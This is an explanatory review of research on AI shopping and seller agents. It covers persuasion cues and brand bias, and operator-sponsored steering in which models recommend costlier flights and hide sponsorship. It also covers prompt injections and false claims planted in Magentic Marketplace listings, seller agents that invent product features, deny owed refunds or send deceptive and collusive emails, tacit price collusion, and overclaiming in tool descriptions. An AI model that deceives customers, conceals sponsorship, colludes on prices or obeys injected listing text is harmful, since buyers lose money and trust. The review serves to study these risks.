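Buecheler and colleagues tested eight language models from four companies, in pairs of one stronger and one weaker model. They dropped one, Amazon's Nova Pro, because it failed to give a usable answer in 21% of trials. They also tested Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text.

The claim of over 10,000 customers had an effect of 13.4% on Llama-3.3-70B and 9.8% on Claude Haiku, but only 1.8% on Claude Sonnet and 2.0% on Jev. The effect of expert endorsement ranged from 1.5% on Jev to 19.8% on GPT-4o. To exploit these differences, a seller needs to know which model the agent uses.

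At equal prices, the expert endorsement attracted all the models in the main comparison, including Claude Sonnet. A cue's price-equivalent depends on how strongly the cue attracts the model and how strongly a higher price deters it, and higher prices strongly deterred Claude Sonnet. Amazon's Nova Micro, by contrast, chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when the prices differed by 10% and there was no cue. With the bestseller claim, it kept choosing the product at more than double the price. This is mainly insensitivity to price, which is arguably worse for the principal than being easily swayed by cues.

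The exact percentages are less certain than the ranking of weak and strong popularity claims, which was much more stable. For the claim of over 10,000 customers, the figure ranged from 10% to more than 26% across individual pairs of headphones. Rewording the question to the agent moved the price equivalents of strong cues by up to eight points. Jev's figure for the 10,000-customer claim rose from 2.0% to 10.8% when it received the product data in a different format.

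These percentages are small compared with those in ACES. According to Allouah and colleagues, an "Overall Pick" badge would let a seller charge 65% to 138% more without losing market share. The badge may be more credible than a seller's own sentence because it comes from the marketplace, but the choice of products probably matters too. Products in ACES differ, so an agent can find reasons to pay more for one of them. In the price-equivalent audit, the alternative is the same product at a lower price, which most models tend to choose. ACES also tested only modest price changes, so a doubled price is probably far outside the range it tested. In a real shop, a cue could be worth much more than it was in the audit if close substitutes are rare.

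Both sellers and auditors can use the method. When Buecheler and colleagues scored nine cues on five pairs of headphones and retested the highest-scoring cue, its price-equivalent was 13.3 percentage points above the average of the nine. They also combined popularity, expert and scarcity cues and found no sign that these weakened one another, so a seller may be able to combine their effects. Wording also affects which software tools agents choose.

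### Familiar names

The name of the shop may influence an agent before the agent reads a description. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026, *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*) tested this with twelve models and a list of 70 online shopping platforms. They kept the product information the same, changed only the name of the platform and asked the model to choose. They ran similar tests with news outlets and scientific journals.

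The models' preferences among shops were weaker than those among news outlets, and depended on the product. They chose Best Buy, an American electronics chain, in 97% of its comparisons when the products were electronics and 51% when they were groceries. This is sensible, because a shop's reputation is evidence about whether a television will arrive and whether the shop will take it back, and a person would use it too.

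Favouring familiar names creates two problems. First, a new shop with better service starts at a disadvantage, and switching to another assistant may not help, because models tended to share their strong preferences. Second, a dishonest seller could borrow a familiar name. The models recognised organisations largely by how their names were written. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% under its X handle. A model that relies on how a name is written may also favour an imitation, though Khan and colleagues did not test this with a fake shop.

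Telling the models to disregard the source had little effect. Most of the twelve models were small. The larger ones had stronger preferences, so these preferences may not weaken as models improve.

### When the operator wants the sale

In the experiments described so far, the influence came from the listing, and the agent had no reason to favour any seller. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the Princeton and University of Washington study that Owens and Law cited, examines an agent that does have such a reason. The agent works for a flight-booking company, and its system prompt, the standing instructions from its operator, suggests prioritising airlines that pay the company a commission but leaves the model free to put the customer first. When a customer asks for a recommendation, the options are a cheap, unsponsored flight and a sponsored one that costs nearly twice as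 much.

The team ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer, and chose the sponsoring airlines at random. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. On average, models recommended the expensive flight to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

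The operator steered the agent here, not the airlines, so better defences against manipulative listings would not have helped. In ACES, agents trusted a product slightly less when its listing carried a "Sponsored" tag. Here, when the operator mentioned the sponsorship in its instructions, most agents sold the product.

The models don't seem to have calculated what the operator would earn. In a follow-up with commissions of 1, 10 and 20%, commission size had a less consistent effect than the customer's wealth. When the customer could afford only the cheap flight, the models recommended the expensive one 21% of the time on average.

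The researchers also had customers ask for a particular unsponsored flight. Every model sometimes mentioned the sponsored alternative anyway. The researchers detected no false statements about either flight, but when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they concealed the sponsorship in about 65% of cases on average. A model that makes few biased recommendations may still conceal sponsorship. Claude Opus 4.5 was among the least willing to recommend the expensive flight, but it almost never disclosed the sponsorship when it mentioned a sponsored flight.

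An instruction to serve only the customer helped with many models but backfired with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, which mostly recommended the sponsored flight more often after receiving it, in many cases more than 90% of the time. A simple request from the customer for a neutral comparison table may work better. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of the study with ten open models and two older OpenAI models. When the customer asked for the table first, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% among the open models and from 53% to zero among the OpenAI models.

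While repeating the study, Maier and colleagues also found three errors in their own set-up, each of which had shifted a reported rate by tens of percentage points. This is a reason for caution about published rates for particular models. The general result is more reliable because it appears across many models and held under two rewordings of the operator's instruction.

### Sales tactics that fail

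Scarcity warnings are a standard tactic for hurrying human shoppers, but they did little to persuade agents in these experiments. No model in the main comparison by Buecheler and colleagues would pay more than 2% extra for a product with a scarcity warning. Claude Sonnet avoided such products, choosing them only 19% of the time at equal prices. In ACES, a scarcity tag had no clear effect on two models and made the third less likely to choose the product. Buecheler and colleagues tested only one scarcity sentence, so another might work better. Still, agents have no fear of missing out for sellers to exploit, and they may treat low stock as a risk to the order.

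Vague praise such as "a popular choice" had almost no effect, worth about a dollar on $130 headphones. Restating a percentage as a fraction, or a rating on a different scale, had no effect on GPT-4o's choices. Endorsements from experts in an unrelated field could even hurt a product. In 144 trials at equal prices, Jev never chose the coffee machine that audio experts recommended.

Cherep and colleagues reported that nudges, including scarcity, consistently shifted agents' choices. This conflicts less than it seems to with the GPT-4o result, where a scarcity warning offset almost no difference in price, because a nudge that weak can still decide nearly every choice between identical products. The same nudge can also make one model more likely to choose a product and another model less likely. Most tricks that a seller copies from a marketing textbook will therefore probably not help.

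### How old are the tested models?

Most of the detailed numbers describe models that few people would now choose for shopping. GPT-4o, the reference model for the price-equivalent audit, was released in May 2024. The ACES figures come from models current in mid-2025. The sponsored-flight study included newer models, such as Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025. By June 2026, five more models had in turn taken the lead on Epoch AI's index of general ability. None of the studies tested Muse or Dots.

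Newer models will probably make fewer simple errors, such as overlooking a lower price. It is harder to predict whether they will put the customer's interests first. Wu and colleagues found that larger models treated customers much better than smaller ones in the Claude and Gemini families, but worse in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families. A model's training seems to affect how it treats customers as much as its ability does, so each new release needs to be tested separately.

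### What does the buyer lose?

If one sentence makes an agent choose one pair of headphones over an identical pair at the same price 100% of the time, the buyer loses nothing. The honest competitor loses a sale, which matters for competition.

The principal starts to lose money when the seller uses the cue to charge more. Suppose the seller of the $130 headphones adds the claim of over 10,000 customers and raises the price by 12%, to $145.60. GPT-4o would still choose them slightly more than half the time. The principal would overpay by $15.60 in those purchases, or about $8 on average across all purchases. With the scarcity warning, the seller could overcharge by no more than about $2. These sums are modest for a single purchase, but an agent that buys every day would repeat the mistake.

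Whether the $15.60 is a loss depends on whether the claim is true. If 10,000 people did buy the headphones, that is some evidence that they are good, and a sensible person might pay a little for the reassurance. Both listings already showed the same rating from the same number of reviewers, so the claim adds less information. Even so, the experiment can't separate the effect of that information from the effect of the wording.

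"9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" state the same fact, so an agent that pays 22% more for a product described the first way is making a mistake. GPT-4o did this, while Llama-3.3-70B and Jev did not.

The sponsored flight is a much clearer case of harm. The customer would pay nearly double for an equivalent flight, and the operator would benefit. The study measured recommendations, so a customer who compared the prices could still refuse. The customer would lose that chance if the agent completed the purchase itself.

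The largest losses would come from false claims, which these experiments barely test. Buecheler and colleagues treated every cue as true of its product, and the AI seller in ACES was told not to invent features. But an agent that can't check a sales figure has no obvious reason to respond differently to an invented one. GPT-4o would pay $17 more for headphones with 10,000 real customers, and a seller with none could probably get the same premium by inventing the figure, even though its headphones may be worse.

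## Simulated marketplaces with AI buyers and AI sellers

In the experiments on single purchases, the sellers could not respond to the buyer. Simulated marketplaces add seller agents that answer questions, make offers and compete with one another, so researchers can follow a purchase from the first search to the payment. They can also observe whether a seller agent starts lying without being asked to and whether several sellers raise their prices together, neither of which is possible with a fixed page of listings.

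### Ordering a meal in Magentic Marketplace

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, a project from Microsoft, built one market of invented Mexican restaurants and another of invented contractors. The larger version of each has 100 customers and 300 businesses, and every one of them has its own agent. Suppose a customer wants a plate of flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The purchase takes four steps:

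1. The buyer agent writes a search query, and the marketplace returns the names and short descriptions of businesses, ten to a page.
2. The buyer agent messages any businesses it likes and asks about dishes, prices and amenities.
3. A seller agent answers, and may send a proposal that lists items, quantities and prices.
4. The buyer agent accepts one proposal by paying for it.

The researchers score each purchase by its value to the customer:

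*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

*P* is the price. *F* is 1 if the order includes every requested item and the business has every requested amenity, and 0 otherwise. *V* is what a suitable meal is worth to the customer, which the team set at twice the average price of the requested items. If flautas cost $11 on average, *V* is $22. An agent that pays $10 at a suitable restaurant gains $12 for its customer, and one that pays $9 at a restaurant without the requested live music loses $9. Consumer welfare is the sum of these scores over all purchases. The all-or-nothing rule is harsh, since a real customer would still get some value from the flautas.

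With ordinary word-matching search, agents running on the leading commercial models did better than both picking at random among restaurants with the right dishes and picking the cheapest of them without checking the amenities. When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. The agents could evidently ask useful questions and compare a few answers, but they had more trouble deciding which restaurants to ask.

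Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* found that raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 lowered welfare by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which probably hurt its result. Figures in the paper's web summary work out to falls of about 8% for GPT-4.1 and 21% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted far more as the list grew, but its customers still ended up worse off. Bansal and colleagues suspect that conversations with unsuitable businesses clutter the agent's working text and make the earliest offers more likely to be bad. A dishonest seller could perhaps lengthen the list by registering under many names, though no seller in the simulation tried this.

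### The first offer usually wins

The agents showed a first-proposal bias, meaning they favored the offer that arrived first. Of the first three proposals to arrive, they paid for the first 60 to 100% of the time and almost never for the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering quickly.

The advantage was sometimes smaller. When GPT-4.1 hired contractors, it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. The samples also look small. Microsoft reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first proposal 93.3% of the time and the third 6.7%, which fits 14 purchases against 1. If one of those 14 had gone to the third proposal instead, the ratio would have dropped from 14 to 6.5. The exact ratio is therefore uncertain, but the preference for the first proposal is hard to doubt because it appeared in every model that completed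 purchases.

Accepting the first offer does no harm when all the offers are equal, but if a better one arrives a moment later, both the customer and the business that made it lose out. When buyers accept the first offer, a seller gains more from replying faster than from lowering its price, and the fastest reply is a standard offer sent before anyone has read the request. A person who asks three plumbers for quotes normally waits for all three. An operator could probably make an agent do the same by having its software hold back proposals until several have arrived.

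Search result order mattered much less here than product order did in ACES. The leading models chose each of three identical businesses about equally often, regardless of its position in the list. Only the small model Qwen3-4B strongly favoured one position, the last.

### Which lies redirected payments

Bansal and colleagues also planted dishonest text in business descriptions. Three versions used persuasion. One claimed false credentials, such as awards the restaurant never won; one invented customer numbers and reviews as social proof; and one appealed to loss aversion with scare stories about food poisoning at competing restaurants. Two other versions were prompt injections, and the stronger one included a false emergency and made-up scandals about competitors.

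The table shows how payments moved, out of an average of three possible. Qwen3-14B is missing because it completed too few purchases to judge.

| Buyer's model | False credentials, social proof and loss aversion | Injected instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Dishonest business usually got less than 1 payment | Usually less than 1 payment |
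| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Dishonest business usually got less than 1 payment | Strong version cut honest restaurants to 1.6 payments |
| GPT-4o | Dishonest business gained payments | Often took all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Gained payments, especially from credentials and social proof | Often took all payments |
| Qwen3-4B | Gained payments, especially from credentials and social proof | Often took all payments |

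The good results in the upper rows may be partly due to the task. The customer wanted particular dishes and amenities, which a false award doesn't provide. Lies about the features that buyers compare should work better, and there is evidence that they do. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed AI buyers two listings for the same product, one honest and one padded with invented features. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had mostly ignored false awards, chose the padded listing at least 95% of the time, as did GPT-4.1 Mini. Llama-3.3-70B nearly always chose it. Gemma-3-27B was the least susceptible, but it still chose a listing with a single invented feature at least 80% of the time. None of these buyers could check the claims, and neither could a smarter model given the same two listings.

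Newer models have replaced all those in the table, and their resistance to injected instructions may be quite different. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) provides some later evidence on ordinary persuasion. It had pairs of agents bargain when only one side knew a relevant fact, using models that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Another model rated the uninformed side's credulity from 0 to 4, with 2 as neutral. Uninformed buyers scored between 2.25 and 2.58, and deal prices moved against whichever side lacked the information. Mild credulity therefore seems to have persisted across several generations of models.

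### Seller agents that deceive without being told to

Researchers wrote the lies in Magentic Marketplace, but three studies from 2026 let the model choose its own words and counted how often it said something false. Yang and colleagues had merchant agents write product listings. Li, Acquisti and colleagues read the emails that rival vending-machine businesses exchanged over a simulated year in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026). *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a test in which customer-service agents can save their company money by denying people what they are owed.

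| Study | Instruction to the agent | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Be honest, but win at all costs | 43–93% of added product features were false | Without the honesty instruction: 82–99% |
| Yang and colleagues | Be honest, but match a rival | 52–83% of added features were false | Without the honesty instruction: 65–88% |
| Li and colleagues | Run the business profitably; nothing about conduct | 12.6% of emails were deceptive, manipulative, collusive or threatening | No runs with a different instruction |
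| KnownLieBench | Avoid the payout; nothing about lying | False claims in 24–25% of cases | Told to follow policy: at most 2.1% for any model reported; told to lie: about 69% |

The rates are not comparable because each study uses a different denominator. Yang and colleagues count only the features that a merchant adds to those it was given, so a merchant that repeats ten true features and invents one scores 100%.

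#### Inventing features to beat a rival

The products in that study come from the catalogues of 3,350 real brands. Each merchant agent sees part of a product's record and its rivals' current listings, then writes its own listing. Adding a true feature that the researchers withheld doesn't count against it, but any claim that the full record doesn't support counts as an invention. Catalogues are rarely complete, so some inventions may be true of the real product, but the merchant stated them as facts with no way of knowing whether they were true.

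The team tried six ways of asking for honesty, including a polite request, a strict order, an ethical appeal and a checklist. Only a warning about lost reputation helped much, and only with two of the four models. When the models were under pressure to win at all costs, the warning brought GPT-4.1 Mini down to 48% and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 43%, but left Gemma at 81% and Llama at 72%.

"Win at all costs" is a strong hint to lie, so these rates probably overstate what an ordinary shopkeeper's agent would do, though a merchant might well write that without meaning the agent to lie. The more useful finding is that agents invented almost nothing when their product differed from everyone else's, but a great deal when many merchants sold the same item. If ten merchants sell the same kettle, anything true that one says about it, the others can say too.

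#### Denying a refund the customer is owed

Of the three designs, KnownLieBench is the best at separating lies from honest mistakes. Before each conversation, the model reads the policy and the customer's record and answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed. Only the cases it answers correctly count towards the result. The model then talks to an AI customer. In the refund cases, a private note tells it that cash refunds count against its performance and that it should avoid them "by any means available to you in the conversation".

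The average is about 24%, but rates differ widely between models. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and GLM-5.2 made no false claims under this pressure, and Claude Opus 4.8 made almost none. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made them in over half the cases and Gemini 3.5 Flash in more than a third. Claude Sonnet 5 rarely lied to save the company money but lied in more than a third of cases when told to, while GPT-5.5 refused even when told to. How a model responds to pressure therefore doesn't reliably predict how it responds to orders.

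These agents don't sell anything, but a buyer agent may meet one when it requests a refund after a price cut, as in OpenAI's example of the television. How sceptical the buyer agent is will then matter. A sceptical AI customer caught 72% of the lies told by the 11 models that lied most, while a trusting one caught 32%. Both could look up the policy, but the sceptic did so more often.

An AI seller can mislead a buyer without making false claims. KnownLieBench does not count it as a lie when an agent pushes the company's preferred option and never mentions the better one. *Used Car Salesbots?* does measure this kind of behavior, on a scale from 0 (an outright lie) to 4, with 2 as neutral. As informed sellers, GPT-5.5 scored 1.13 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 1.04. They rarely lied outright, but they misled the buyer or withheld helpful facts. A buyer agent that checks only whether statements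 are true would miss most of this behavior.

#### False claims between rival businesses

Li and colleagues used the mildest instruction. Their agents, usually four at a time, ran competing vending businesses at one location, and each started with $500. The agents could email each other and trade stock or money. The team examined 2,583 emails from 20 runs with 13 models and found at least one bad email in every run. About 65% of the bad emails made false factual claims, and about 21% attempted collusion.

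Intent is much harder to establish here. Summaries of the agent's reasoning were available for 218 bad emails and confirmed bad intent in 33, mostly cases of collusion. They confirmed it in none of the 131 false factual claims. Many of those were claims to have made a payment, and the agent could have checked every one against its own bank record. In 73% of cases, it had read that record within the previous simulated day. This looks more like carelessness than deliberate deception, although the summaries may leave out some of what the model considered.

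Carelessness can harm the recipient just as much. Agents kept only 31.5% of their promises to send money or goods when the promise came in an unobjectionable email, compared with 56.9% when it came in an objectionable one. The second rate may be higher because a collusive or manipulative plan gave the agents a reason to follow through.

No run included an honesty instruction or a different goal, so it is unclear how much of the 12.6% comes from competition. Some comparisons within the data suggest that competition may contribute. An agent that had recently received a bad email from a rival had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back. Low stock raised the odds of sending a bad email by a factor of 1.58, but this link weakened when judges from other model families classified the emails. More capable models behaved no better or worse than less capable ones. The 12.6% rate may be too low, because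 in a check of 50 emails that one author had labelled by hand, the first stage of the classifier caught only 57% of the bad ones.

### Higher prices without an agreement

Some of the emails openly proposed fixing prices. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 emailed a competitor running on Gemini 3 Pro to suggest that they both charge $2.50 for standard snacks and $3 for water. A regulator who read that email would recognize it as an attempt to fix prices. Agents can also reach high prices without communicating, which is much harder to prove.

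Sellers can earn more if they all keep prices above the competitive level. Suppose two vendors sell similar data tools at negligible cost. A vendor that charges *p* cents while its rival charges *r* cents sells 120 − 2*p* + *r* calls a day. Its income is highest at *p* = (120 + *r*)/4, so if each vendor sets its best price given the other's, both charge 40 cents and earn $32 a day. This is the Bertrand–Nash equilibrium, which serves as the competitive price. If both charged 60 cents, each would earn $36. But either could then cut its price to 45 cents and earn $40.50, leaving the other with $27. A vendor that expects a price cut to start a price war that returns both to $32 may keep its price at 60 cents.

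Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put language models in this position. In a version updated in August 2026, each agent sees all past prices and its own sales, and is instructed to maximise long-term profit. The instruction doesn't mention collusion, retaliation or price wars, or reveal that the competitor is also a machine. The agents can communicate only through their prices. They still settle quickly and consistently on prices above the competitive level.

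Changing a few lines of the agent's instructions made a large difference. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, while another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Prices were too high under both, but under the first, profits came close to a monopolist's. A vendor could easily write the first version in good faith.

To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's latest reasoning with a passage from another run about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices, which shows that this reasoning affects the price. The pricing data also fit a pattern of punishment, in which an agent responds to a low price by setting low prices itself for several rounds.

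The main result held with GPT-5.2 and when the two firms used different pricing agents. It is less clear how well it would hold in a real market. Li and colleagues cite 2026 work by Keppo and others, which found that this kind of collusion weakens when agents differ as much as they do in practice. The pricing experiment also used a demand formula in place of buyers, so it didn't test whether buyer agents that search more widely would lower prices.

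### When the platform helps the sellers

To measure how much a marketplace and its sellers can hurt the buyer without any agreement, *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* simulates a platform that sets the ranking and six sellers that choose their wording and bids. The buyer agent is a formula, with biases based on measurements from ACES and other studies. It scores each product as

*U* = *α* × quality − *β* × price + *B*

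where *α* and *β* are the weights on quality and price, and *B* adds up the effects of position, badges, persuasive wording and decoys. The agent then chooses with the same kind of probability rule that Allouah and colleagues used for ACES. Platform and sellers learn by trial and error over 20,000 rounds which settings earn them the most. The customer's benefit is the quality of the chosen product minus its price.

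| Who learns to exploit the buyer agent | Customer's benefit | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody; the platform ranks by quality | 0.303 | – |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | About 10% better |
| Platform only | 0.222 | 27% worse |
| Both | 0.191 | 37% worse |

When both sides learn, customers lose more than twice the 17% or so they would lose if the two effects added up. This is because a platform that ranks by bids lets sellers of poor products buy the positions where persuasive wording works best. The worst of the six products made up 5.5% of sales when the platform ranked by quality and 18.6% when it weighted bids.

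Surprisingly, customers do better when only the sellers learn. In the model, good products earn higher margins, so their sellers can spend more on polishing descriptions, and persuasive wording becomes a sign of quality. The merchants in Yang's study are a reason to doubt this, because inventing a feature costs nothing and a seller of bad products can do it as easily as anyone else.

The simulation also suggests limiting how much bids count in the ranking. Sellers' tactics did no harm on average when bids made up no more than two-thirds of the ranking score, but they became very harmful when bids alone determined it. The paper describes this change as abrupt, although it tested no values in between, so the harm could begin anywhere above two-thirds. The buyer's biases are fixed in the formula, and position bias alone accounted for about four-fifths of the harm, so a model that is less sensitive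 to position would also change the result.

### Invented goods, scripted sellers and known truths

Transactions in Magentic Marketplace end with payment, and no meal is delivered. The simulation uses the catalogue to judge whether the meal was right, so it cannot include sellers who substitute products or deliver less than was ordered. Yang and colleagues used real catalogues, but no customer received a product.

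The researchers also scripted much of what the sellers did. The payment figures from Magentic Marketplace measure resistance to only a handful of texts. In the studies of spontaneous deception, the models made up their own lies, but under pressure that the researchers had chosen. *BazaarBench* (2026) has a good design for separating the models' own behavior from the effects of the researchers' instructions. It saves a simulated second-hand market on its thirtieth day, then restarts the same 20 agents from that point with ordinary instructions, with sales deadlines added, or with orders to defraud. Any difference between the runs should come mainly from the added instructions.

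Microsoft also acknowledges that its simulated markets are static. Buyers don't remember who cheated them, and sellers don't learn which claims bring in orders. Memory could reduce cheating over time and learning could increase it, so it is hard to tell whether the simulations overstate or understate cheating.

The researchers could count false claims because they had the full product record, the simulator's log or the written refund policy to check each statement against. Real buyer agents and marketplaces seldom have such records, and marketplaces mostly hear from customers who complain. Tang and colleagues' market for data tools is closer to real conditions. They give the seller agents a neutral instruction and score each purchase against what tools already on sale returned.

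## Markets for software tools: when sellers write the descriptions

A vendor can write almost anything in a tool description at no cost, and a buyer agent usually can't check the text before it pays. Economists call such statements cheap talk. Their theory predicts when cheap talk is still informative to the buyer, and an experiment with real tools lets us compare that prediction with what AI sellers do.

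### What theory predicts when claims are free

Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that a better-informed sender will in effect report only a range in which the truth lies. These reports can be more informative when the sender and receiver want similar things.

*Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024) sets out a standard version of their model, which is easy to apply to tools. Suppose a tool can answer some share of a buyer's questions. Every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, and only the vendor knows the true one. The buyer wants an accurate estimate, while the vendor wants the estimate to be ten points too high. The buyer can't trust an exact figure, because every vendor would add ten points. But two vague messages can work, with vendors below 30% saying "low" and the rest saying "high". The buyer then assumes the middle of the range, which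 is 15% for "low" and 65% for "high". A vendor at 25% wants the buyer to estimate 35%. The estimate from "low" is 20 points away from that and the estimate from "high" is 30 points away, so the vendor truthfully says "low".

If the vendor wants the estimate to be too high by *b*, the dividing line is at ½ − 2*b*. That is 30% when *b* = 0.1 and zero when *b* = 0.25, at which point messages carry no information.

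Most sellers want the sale, whatever the buyer believes. If one message made buyers say yes, every seller would send it, so a sensible buyer would ignore it. Economists call this outcome babbling. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, showed that senders with known motives, such as salespeople, can still convey some information. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two products and a buyer who wants at most one. The seller doesn't care which one it sells, so it has no reason to lie about which is better. If the value of each product, and of buying nothing, is random between 0 and 1, honest advice raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. By the same logic, a buyer could believe a vendor about which of its own two scrapers suits a request, but not about whether either is better than a competitor's. Wolitzky suspects that this honesty is fragile, because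 a seller with even a slight preference for one product might recommend that one.

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes what can happen to a market when buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. Suppose a good tool costs its vendor 7 cents a call to run and is worth 10 cents to the buyer, while a bad tool costs 1 cent and is worth 2. If half the tools are good, a buyer who can't tell them apart expects 6 cents of value per call and will pay no more than that. Vendors of good tools would lose at least a cent on every call, so they leave. Only bad tools remain, and the price drops to 2 cents or less. Buyers and vendors lose the 3 cents of value they would have shared on each call to a good tool.

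Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom reached the opposite result in 1981 for sellers who can stay silent but can't lie. Suppose three tools return 12, 8 and 4 of the fields that buyers want, and each vendor can prove its number. The vendor with 12 does so. Buyers then expect the other two tools to return 6 on average, so the vendor with 8 proves its number too. Only the worst tool's vendor is still silent, and buyers can infer that its tool returns 4. Milgrom's *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) gives examples of the evidence that sellers present, such as an audited financial statement or a chart of a furnace's lifetime costs.

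Many real claims fall between these extremes. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, assumed that lying carries some penalty for the sender, perhaps a fine, the effort of faking a record or plain discomfort. Nearly every sender then exaggerates. A large penalty keeps the exaggeration slight, so the buyer learns almost the whole truth, but with a small penalty many senders make the same top claim, and the buyer learns little from it. An AI seller's trained reluctance to contradict its own evidence might work like such a penalty, but theory can't establish how strong that reluctance is in any particular model. Kartik also assumes that the buyer allows for exaggeration, which a buyer agent may not do.

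### A market in which every tool's ability is known

To study how AI sellers behave, Tang and colleagues built one market from ten Amazon data tools and another from ten Instagram tools. They searched the Apify store for each platform's name and took the most used tools, one per vendor. They ignored the tools' descriptions when choosing, so some tools in the Amazon market were useless for that market's questions.

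For each platform, the team chose 30 targets, from famous to obscure, and 12 fields. On Amazon, the targets are products, and the fields range from the price to the specification table. Each pair of target and field makes one question, such as "What is this product's bestseller rank?", for a total of 360 questions per platform.

Before opening the market, the researchers ran every tool on every target and recorded which fields came back. These 600 runs cost $8.94. Fixed rules graded the results, so no language model judged whether a tool worked. The best Amazon tool answered 92% of the questions. On Amazon, a buyer choosing at random would succeed 28% of the time, and one that picked a tool able to answer whenever one existed would succeed 98% of the time. On Instagram, these rates are 35% and 94%.

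The buyers were two coding agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5 and Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol. For each question, a buyer started a new session, read the ten descriptions in random order and called one tool. The session ended there, and the team looked up whether that tool had returned the answer.

Each tool had its own seller agent, which saw the vendor's original description, the tool's input format and one real output record. It also saw every tool's current description and how often buyers had chosen each tool in the previous round, but not the buyers' questions. Its objective was to get its tool chosen more often in the next round. The agent was neither encouraged to exaggerate nor asked to be honest.

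The team tested five seller models: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In each market, one model ran all ten sellers. Testing each seller model with two buyers on two platforms gave 20 markets. Each market had one round with the vendors' own descriptions, followed by 19 rounds of rewriting.

Four measures matter here:

- Claimed fields: the fields, out of the 12, that a description says the tool returns.
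- Unsupported claims: claimed fields that are missing from the output record the seller saw. This measures honesty.
- Overclaimed fields: claimed fields that the tool returns for fewer than half of the 30 targets. This measures accuracy.
- Task success: the share of the 360 questions for which the chosen tool returns the requested field.

A field that a description claims is unsupported if the seller's output record doesn't contain it, and overclaimed if the tool returns it for fewer than half of the targets. Suppose a description claims price, rating, rank and specification table. The seller's record contains all of these except the table, so the table is unsupported. The table and the rank are both overclaimed, because the tool returns each for fewer than half of the 30 products (the rank for only 8).

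Gemini 3.8 Flash counted the claims in every market. Because it was also one of the sellers, the team had Claude Opus 5 recount a sample. The two models agreed on 97% of the decisions for Amazon and 99% for Instagram.

### Four restrained sellers and one that was not

In all 20 markets, the sellers claimed more and more fields. Tang and colleagues call this toolflation, by analogy with monetary inflation. Under every seller model, the new claims included fields that the tools mostly failed to return. On Amazon, the vendors' own descriptions averaged 0.4 overclaimed fields. In the last five rounds, the average was between 0.9 and 1.6 under four of the models and 5.6 under Gemini 3.8 Flash.

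The models differed even more in how many unsupported claims they made. Gemini 3.8 Flash's final descriptions averaged 4.7 on Amazon and 3.3 on Instagram, while no other model exceeded 0.8 on either platform. The vendors' Amazon descriptions already had about 0.5 each, so the other four models added few claims that their evidence contradicted, but they didn't remove the existing ones.

The next table compares the vendors' descriptions with the last five rounds under each model. Where the two buyer agents differed in task success, the table gives the range. The best tool's share is the average over the two buyers.

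| Who wrote the descriptions | Task success, Amazon | Task success, Instagram | Best tool's share of choices, Amazon | Best tool's share, Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vendors | 87–89% | 74–80% | 63% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91–92% | 78–92% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83–93% | 89–92% | 49% | 65% |
| Grok 4.6 | 89–94% | 90–93% | 47% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 87–90% | 75% | 21% | 86% |
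| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29–31% | 40% | 11% | 16% |

Under the four restrained models, buyers' task success ended above its starting level in 11 of the 16 markets and never ended more than seven points below it. Although sellers were competing only for orders, their descriptions became more useful because they listed each tool's fields, which helps a buyer pick the right tool for a question.

The best tool's share of buyers' choices fell by at least ten points in seven of the ten combinations of seller model and platform. With DeepSeek sellers on Amazon, it fell by two-thirds, but buyers were barely worse off because they chose other capable tools instead. These figures are averages, and buyers differed widely. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the seller on Amazon, the best tool ended up with 90% of Claude Code's choices and 8% of Codex's.

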